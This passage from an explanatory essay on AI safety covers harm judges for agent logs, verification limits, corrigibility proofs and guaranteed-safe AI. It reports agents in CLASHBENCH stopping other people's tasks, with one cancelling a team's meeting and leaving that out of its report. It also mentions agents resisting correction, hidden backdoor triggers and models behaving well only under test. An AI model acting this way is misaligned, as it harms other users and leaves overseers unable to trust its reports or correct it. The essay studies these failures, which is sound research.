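| Environment judge missed it | 10 | 18 |

The log judge found 60 per cent of the harms and the environment judge 78 per cent. Together they found 86 per cent. In most of the harms that only the log judge found, the agent had complied with a harmful request but left no lasting change. The environment judge could also miss a deletion, because without a record of the original state it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. The dont-disturb constraint avoids this problem by comparing every state with the first.

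The log judge raised a false alarm on 6 of 86 harmless computer-use episodes, the environment judge on 14, and at least one of the two on 15. The environment judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 browser tasks.

Giving one judge both the log and the environment worked less well than combining separate verdicts from two judges. On the computer-use episodes, the single judge found 69 per cent of the harms, against 77 per cent for the two combined. It also made about half as many tool calls as the judge with only the environment, apparently because it relied on the log instead of inspecting the environment. Setia and colleagues suggest running the environment judge once over a set of tasks and turning whatever it finds into exact checks. They don't propose it as a live monitor, because it is expensive and its results vary.

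### Taking what someone else is using

The corridor dispute has a close equivalent on shared computers. In *CLASHBENCH*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that needed a resource another task was already using. The 268 cases cover computing resources, such as disk space and graphics processors, and a few everyday ones, such as meeting rooms. The agents had enough access to stop the existing task, but no information about who owned it or whether they were allowed to stop it. Automatic checks recorded whether the new task succeeded and whether the existing one was still working.

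Xie and colleagues tested 30 combinations of 17 models and three coding programs. In 44.5 per cent of runs, the agent completed its task and the existing task failed. The rate ranged from 25.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code. In one run, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for eight people. It cancelled another team's recurring meeting to free one, and told its user only that it had booked the room and sent the invitations.

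A model used to classify the logs labelled 57.1 per cent of runs as deliberate interference. Its labels matched a manual check in 49 of 50 sampled cases. Agents that explicitly recognised the conflict interfered 68.5 per cent of the time, compared with 36.1 per cent for those that didn't, though an agent has to notice a task before it can deliberately stop it. After successful takeovers, 31.9 per cent of the final reports mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

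Asking agents to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate of successful takeovers by about 6 percentage points, to 38.2 per cent. Telling them they were allowed to stop local processes raised it by about 6 points. But a user's permission doesn't necessarily make a takeover acceptable, because the task may belong to someone else.

Every case contains a conflict by design, so the rates describe how agents behave in a conflict, not how often conflicts arise. Most combinations ran each case only once. Xie and colleagues recommend tools that record ownership and limit what each agent can change. With ownership on record, "don't stop a task or cancel a booking that belongs to someone else" becomes an exact rule, but it would still allow an agent to slow down another person's work by using most of a shared processor.

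### Several agents at once

Every agent can pass its own check while the person the checks are meant to protect gets no benefit. Suppose two delivery robots take turns blocking the corridor, the first at steps 1 and 2, the second at steps 3 and 4, and so on. The rule covers only a robot's own position, and each robot moves out of the way within two steps, so both comply, but the wheelchair user never gets through. A monitor for the whole corridor would raise an alarm at step 3.

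*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that teams of language-model agents acted less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. Most of the difference depended on whether the agents tested for problems, discovered them and fixed them, and it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for these three behaviours. Appointing one agent as safety lead raised the safety score by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, and the same three behaviours accounted for about three quarters of that gain. An agent that skips a test because it expects another agent to run it may break no rule, so a monitor that checks only for forbidden calls would miss the problem.

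*Worse Together* (2026) found that, in four simulated settings, serving several users through separate agents often gave worse results than serving them all through one coordinator. The size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, depended on the model and the setting. Some agents stopped taking part or left work unfinished, and some users' requests never reached the agent that needed them. A team lead or extra guidance could make up for this in controlled settings, but the paper warns that shared workspaces may have neither. If the agents belong to different companies, it isn't clear who would appoint the lead.

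## How much does a proof about a model say about the world?

A proof covers every case in a model, unlike the tests of language-model agents. But it depends on a specification, a model and sensor readings, any of which may be wrong, so a correct proof can still fail to protect anyone.

### Three gaps

Suppose the corridor robot's designers have proved the two-step rule for a corridor with a bay.

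The bay turns out to be in front of an accessible toilet. The robot parks there and clears the corridor on time, but a man inside the toilet can't open the door. Trapping him breaks no rule because the specification refers only to the corridor and the person waiting for it, and omits the interests of the man inside.

The designers add a rule that the robot's movements never cause a collision with a person, and they prove that too. In their model, only people and the robot move. The real building has an automatic door whose sensor reacts when the robot backs into the bay, and the door swings into the wheelchair user. This time the rule was right, but the model omitted a cause of harm.

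On another day the sensors misreport the robot's position. The robot tracks its position by counting wheel turns, and after a skid the count puts it in the bay when half of it is still in the corridor. The program does what the designers proved it would do, because the corridor is clear according to its data.

A camera on the wall would show that the position was wrong, and an accident report would reveal the door. But comparing the robot's log with the rules would not reveal the trapped man, because the log shows no violation.

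Even with an accurate sensor, designers must choose how to turn continuous readings into the true-or-false statements that a logic needs, and Charisi and colleagues point out that there are many ways to do this. For example, if "in the bay" becomes true when the robot's centre crosses the line, half the robot can still be outside the bay and in someone's way.

Such gaps occur in practice. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for catching space debris, for which engineers formalised 20 requirements. Some that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs. The tests revealed a memory error in the code that runs every Lean program, which the proof did not cover.

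### What no program can decide

Computability sets a different kind of limit. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a general procedure that decides, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For the corridor, the argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose a checker could decide, for every robot program, whether it ever blocks the corridor.
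2. Take any program P that only calculates. Write a robot program that stays in its dock, runs P and, if P ever finishes, parks in the corridor.
3. This robot program blocks the corridor exactly when P finishes.
4. The checker could therefore decide whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, because a program could consult the procedure about itself and then do the opposite.

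Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies the same construction to corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown, and shows that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever resist. Nayebi adds that an oversight procedure, such as a debate between AI systems, doesn't make this decidable if the agents can consult it too.

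The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but not proofs about particular programs. The corridor model has at most twenty states, so a search of it always finishes. In principle, a search of any real computer's states would also finish, because its memory is finite, but 300 bits of memory already have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

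Designers can also write programs with a proof in mind and reject any program that their checker can't decide. Or they can put a small verified gate between the program and the motors. If the gate stops every move into the corridor, the robot program in step 2 never blocks the corridor, whether or not P finishes. A less restrictive shield works in the same way.

Nayebi's own solution is to check only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi states that a randomised procedure can then decide quickly whether the probability of misbehaviour is exactly zero. This claim looks too strong, because an agent could choose random values and misbehave only if they solve a logic puzzle written into its code. Deciding whether the probability is zero would then mean deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, and no known method does that quickly for every puzzle. Trial runs can support a weaker claim, since after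 3,000 independent runs without misbehaviour, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the probability per run is below 0.1 per cent.

Nayebi also designs an agent that should be corrigible by construction. The agent adds up five weighted scores: one each for deferring to its overseer, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that doing the task better never makes up for a lapse in safety. This works in a single step because the task score is bounded, just as a fixed penalty works if the gain from breaking a rule has a known limit.

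The multi-step theorem is much narrower than it looks because it excludes any agent that plans far ahead. It assumes that each safety margin is more than twice the largest total reward the agent could collect in all later steps. The smallest margin is at most the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of the largest total for one step. The assumption can therefore hold only if the agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now.

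Corrigibility also doesn't guarantee that the agent does any good. Nayebi proves that the two are independent, since an agent can wait for permission, get it, and then do harm. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes a vigilant overseer who switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse than shutdown. But the overseer is the only human in the model. The theorem can therefore hold while the agent blocks the corridor and keeps the wheelchair user waiting, if the overseer is a dispatcher at the delivery company who doesn't mind.

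### The case for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to supply quantitative guarantees, with the model included as part of the evidence. (Dalrymple is the researcher who hopes to specify safety through people's boundaries.) Their approach has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what its designers are unsure about.
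- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally at a level of risk that society has chosen by collective deliberation.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

They require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

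The calculation about slipping wheels is a small example, with a risk of 1 per cent from the middle cell against a limit of 5 per cent. Suppose the designers think there is a one in ten chance that the wheels slip twice as often as the model assumes, which would raise the risk to 4 per cent. The weighted average over the two models is then 1.3 per cent. This average accounts for the designers' doubt about slipping, but not for the automatic door, which neither model includes.

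Their main argument is that tests alone can't justify enough confidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could plant a hidden trigger that no feasible test would find, or a system could recognise a test and behave well only then. Conditions also change. A driverless car may cover a million miles safely and then do worse once human drivers learn they can push in front of it.

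AI has been compared with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. That improvement is good evidence for the value of modelling but weaker evidence for the value of proof, because structural engineers work with estimates and safety margins.

### Dickson's objections

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) centres on the argument that engineers can prove facts about symbols but can only estimate what happens in the world. NASA engineers used a verification tool on the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The result covered bugs in the code, but not a faulty transistor or the success of the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the failure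 risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

Biological threats are much harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Nobody has the measurements needed to start such a simulation of a person. Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the DNA synthesiser on the bench is the one the proof describes. Someone who uses an AI system over the internet has no way to check whether that system matches its proof.

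A reader replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the proposals make. For instance, proving that a synthesiser can't produce certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. The reader is right, though such a machine offers no protection against pathogens the proof doesn't cover.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote another proposal that Dickson criticises, also defended the modelling in the discussion of Dickson's article. He argued that known physical laws cover everyday life and that engineers have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits. Another participant replied that these models are separate approximations that depend on measurements, and that nobody could predict from quantum theory alone how water freezes under pressure.

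A reader who favours verification raised the objection that matters most for other-regarding constraints. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because this is a fact about the program, but it is much harder to prove that the program harms nothing elsewhere. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody's old database server, and ruling this out would require a model of that server and every other system the program might reach. Protecting other people from an agent therefore requires a model of them as well as the agent, whereas protecting the agent from them may only require proving that it handles any input correctly.

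Omohundro's answer was to concentrate on securing infrastructure against AI, so that the proof is about whatever needs protection. The owner of the building could prove that no command from a robot keeps the lift doors shut, but there is no comparable way to verify the wheelchair user.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, Omohundro's co-author, describes a proof about a learned system. Researchers extracted the method that a neural network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved it correct for all numbers. But addition has an exact definition, unlike "don't harm anyone". The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified tools but argues that building them can't replace other work on AI safety.

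Two years later, most of the visible progress has been in software. The robots in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* are reliable only within a limited set of conditions, and a change in those conditions can invalidate the verification. Engineers often deal with this by making the world more like the model, as with a maintenance robot that works in a fenced solar farm. For the corridor, this would mean closing it to people whenever the robot crosses. The proof would then hold, but the wheelchair user would wait longer.

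### Cheaper proofs

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but did not expect it to help with modelling or specification soon. The prediction about proofs has quickly come true. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took over 20 person-years and about 480,000 lines of specification and proof, according to *CSLib* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project produced a billion lines of proof code, as Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), published a month before the report on the libraries, describes how Claude, largely on its own, wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days.

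The library proofs are hard to compare directly with the seL4 proof because they needed a much simpler specification. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, and had to write that specification first. The new proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data to the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish that each program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux. All 239 programs could share this one short requirement. The results show that proof now takes much less effort, but not how much effort it would take to specify something more particular.

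When proofs take less work, engineers can also verify more of the layers below a program's source code. The security company Zellic has published a proof about a complete program running under Linux on x86 processors, which are more common than RISC-V processors and harder to model. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that proofs about machine code don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs. Such proofs match more closely what the computer does, but they don't make the model of the corridor any more accurate.

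Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid one. But the checker can't reject a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a mistake in the corridor model keeps "waiting" from ever becoming true. As with the camera that missed her, the two-step rule then never applies, so the checker accepts the proof. The designers could catch this mistake by also checking that the model allows a run in which she waits while the robot is in the way.

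Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Microsoft has organised its work on cryptographic software accordingly, as *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes. AI agents help with the verification, while people concentrate on reviewing the formal statements, which come from published standards. The corridor robot's designers would have to write much of the equivalent standard themselves and decide whom it protects.

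Quick proofs do make it easier for them to correct their mistakes. They can add the door to the model and rerun everything, or compare ten versions of the rule by looking at the oddest behaviour each one allows. They might even notice that the robot spends a lot of time in the bay, but somebody still has to tell them what is behind it.

### What conduct reveals about an agent's estimate of harm

If the designers can't model the robot's surroundings well enough, they might try to infer from its behaviour whether it expects to harm anyone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far this is possible. It treats an agent as if it had a causal model and chose the action that model predicts will turn out best. It also assumes the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts how often each outcome follows each of its actions.

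They define harm by the comparative account, so the agent's estimate is the probability that the person does badly but would have done well under a default action. Let $p_0$ be the share of good outcomes under the default and $p_1$ the share under the action it takes. Then

$$\max\{0,\; p_0 - p_1\} \;\le\; \text{estimated harm} \;\le\; \min\{p_0,\; 1 - p_1\}$$

The printed theorem has $p_1$ where it should have $1 - p_1$. For the two treatments discussed earlier, it gives a harm between 0.3 and 0.5, but the correct range is 0 to 0.2.

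Suppose the wheelchair user reaches her appointments on 90 per cent of days when the robot stays in its dock and on 70 per cent of days when it drives through. A grounded robot must believe that driving through makes her miss between 20 and 30 per cent of her appointments. If both figures were 50 per cent, its estimate could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent. The theorem shows that observers can often narrow down an agent's view of harm, although the paper's introduction states that they can't infer it from behaviour alone.

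A robot's conduct can never show that it believes it is treating a wheelchair user unfairly, or that it believes it is being even roughly fair. Fair treatment here means that she would have fared equally well if she didn't use a wheelchair. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the robot's conduct only narrows the difference it believes the wheelchair makes to a range that always has a width of 1 and includes zero.

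The limits on harm come from the assumption of grounding, not from anything special about the robot. Anyone with the attendance figures could calculate these limits, and the actual harm lies within them. If the robot's training recorded only deliveries and so taught it nothing about her appointments, we have no reason to assume it is grounded about them.

Predictions of an agent's behaviour become less reliable when the agent moves to new conditions. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect a disease and blood pressure. Doctors consider using it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two causal models fit everything observed so far, but the first treatment is better under one model and the second is better under the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI might believe that the second treatment is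 better than the first by as much as 0.8, or worse by as much as 0.4. If the AI knows only that some part of its surroundings has changed, but not how, observers can't rule out any decision.

Bellot and colleagues take this as support for the guaranteed-safety programme's proposal to design explicit world models. Inspectors could then look up the robot's estimate of harm instead of inferring it, but they would still have to check whether the lift was working.
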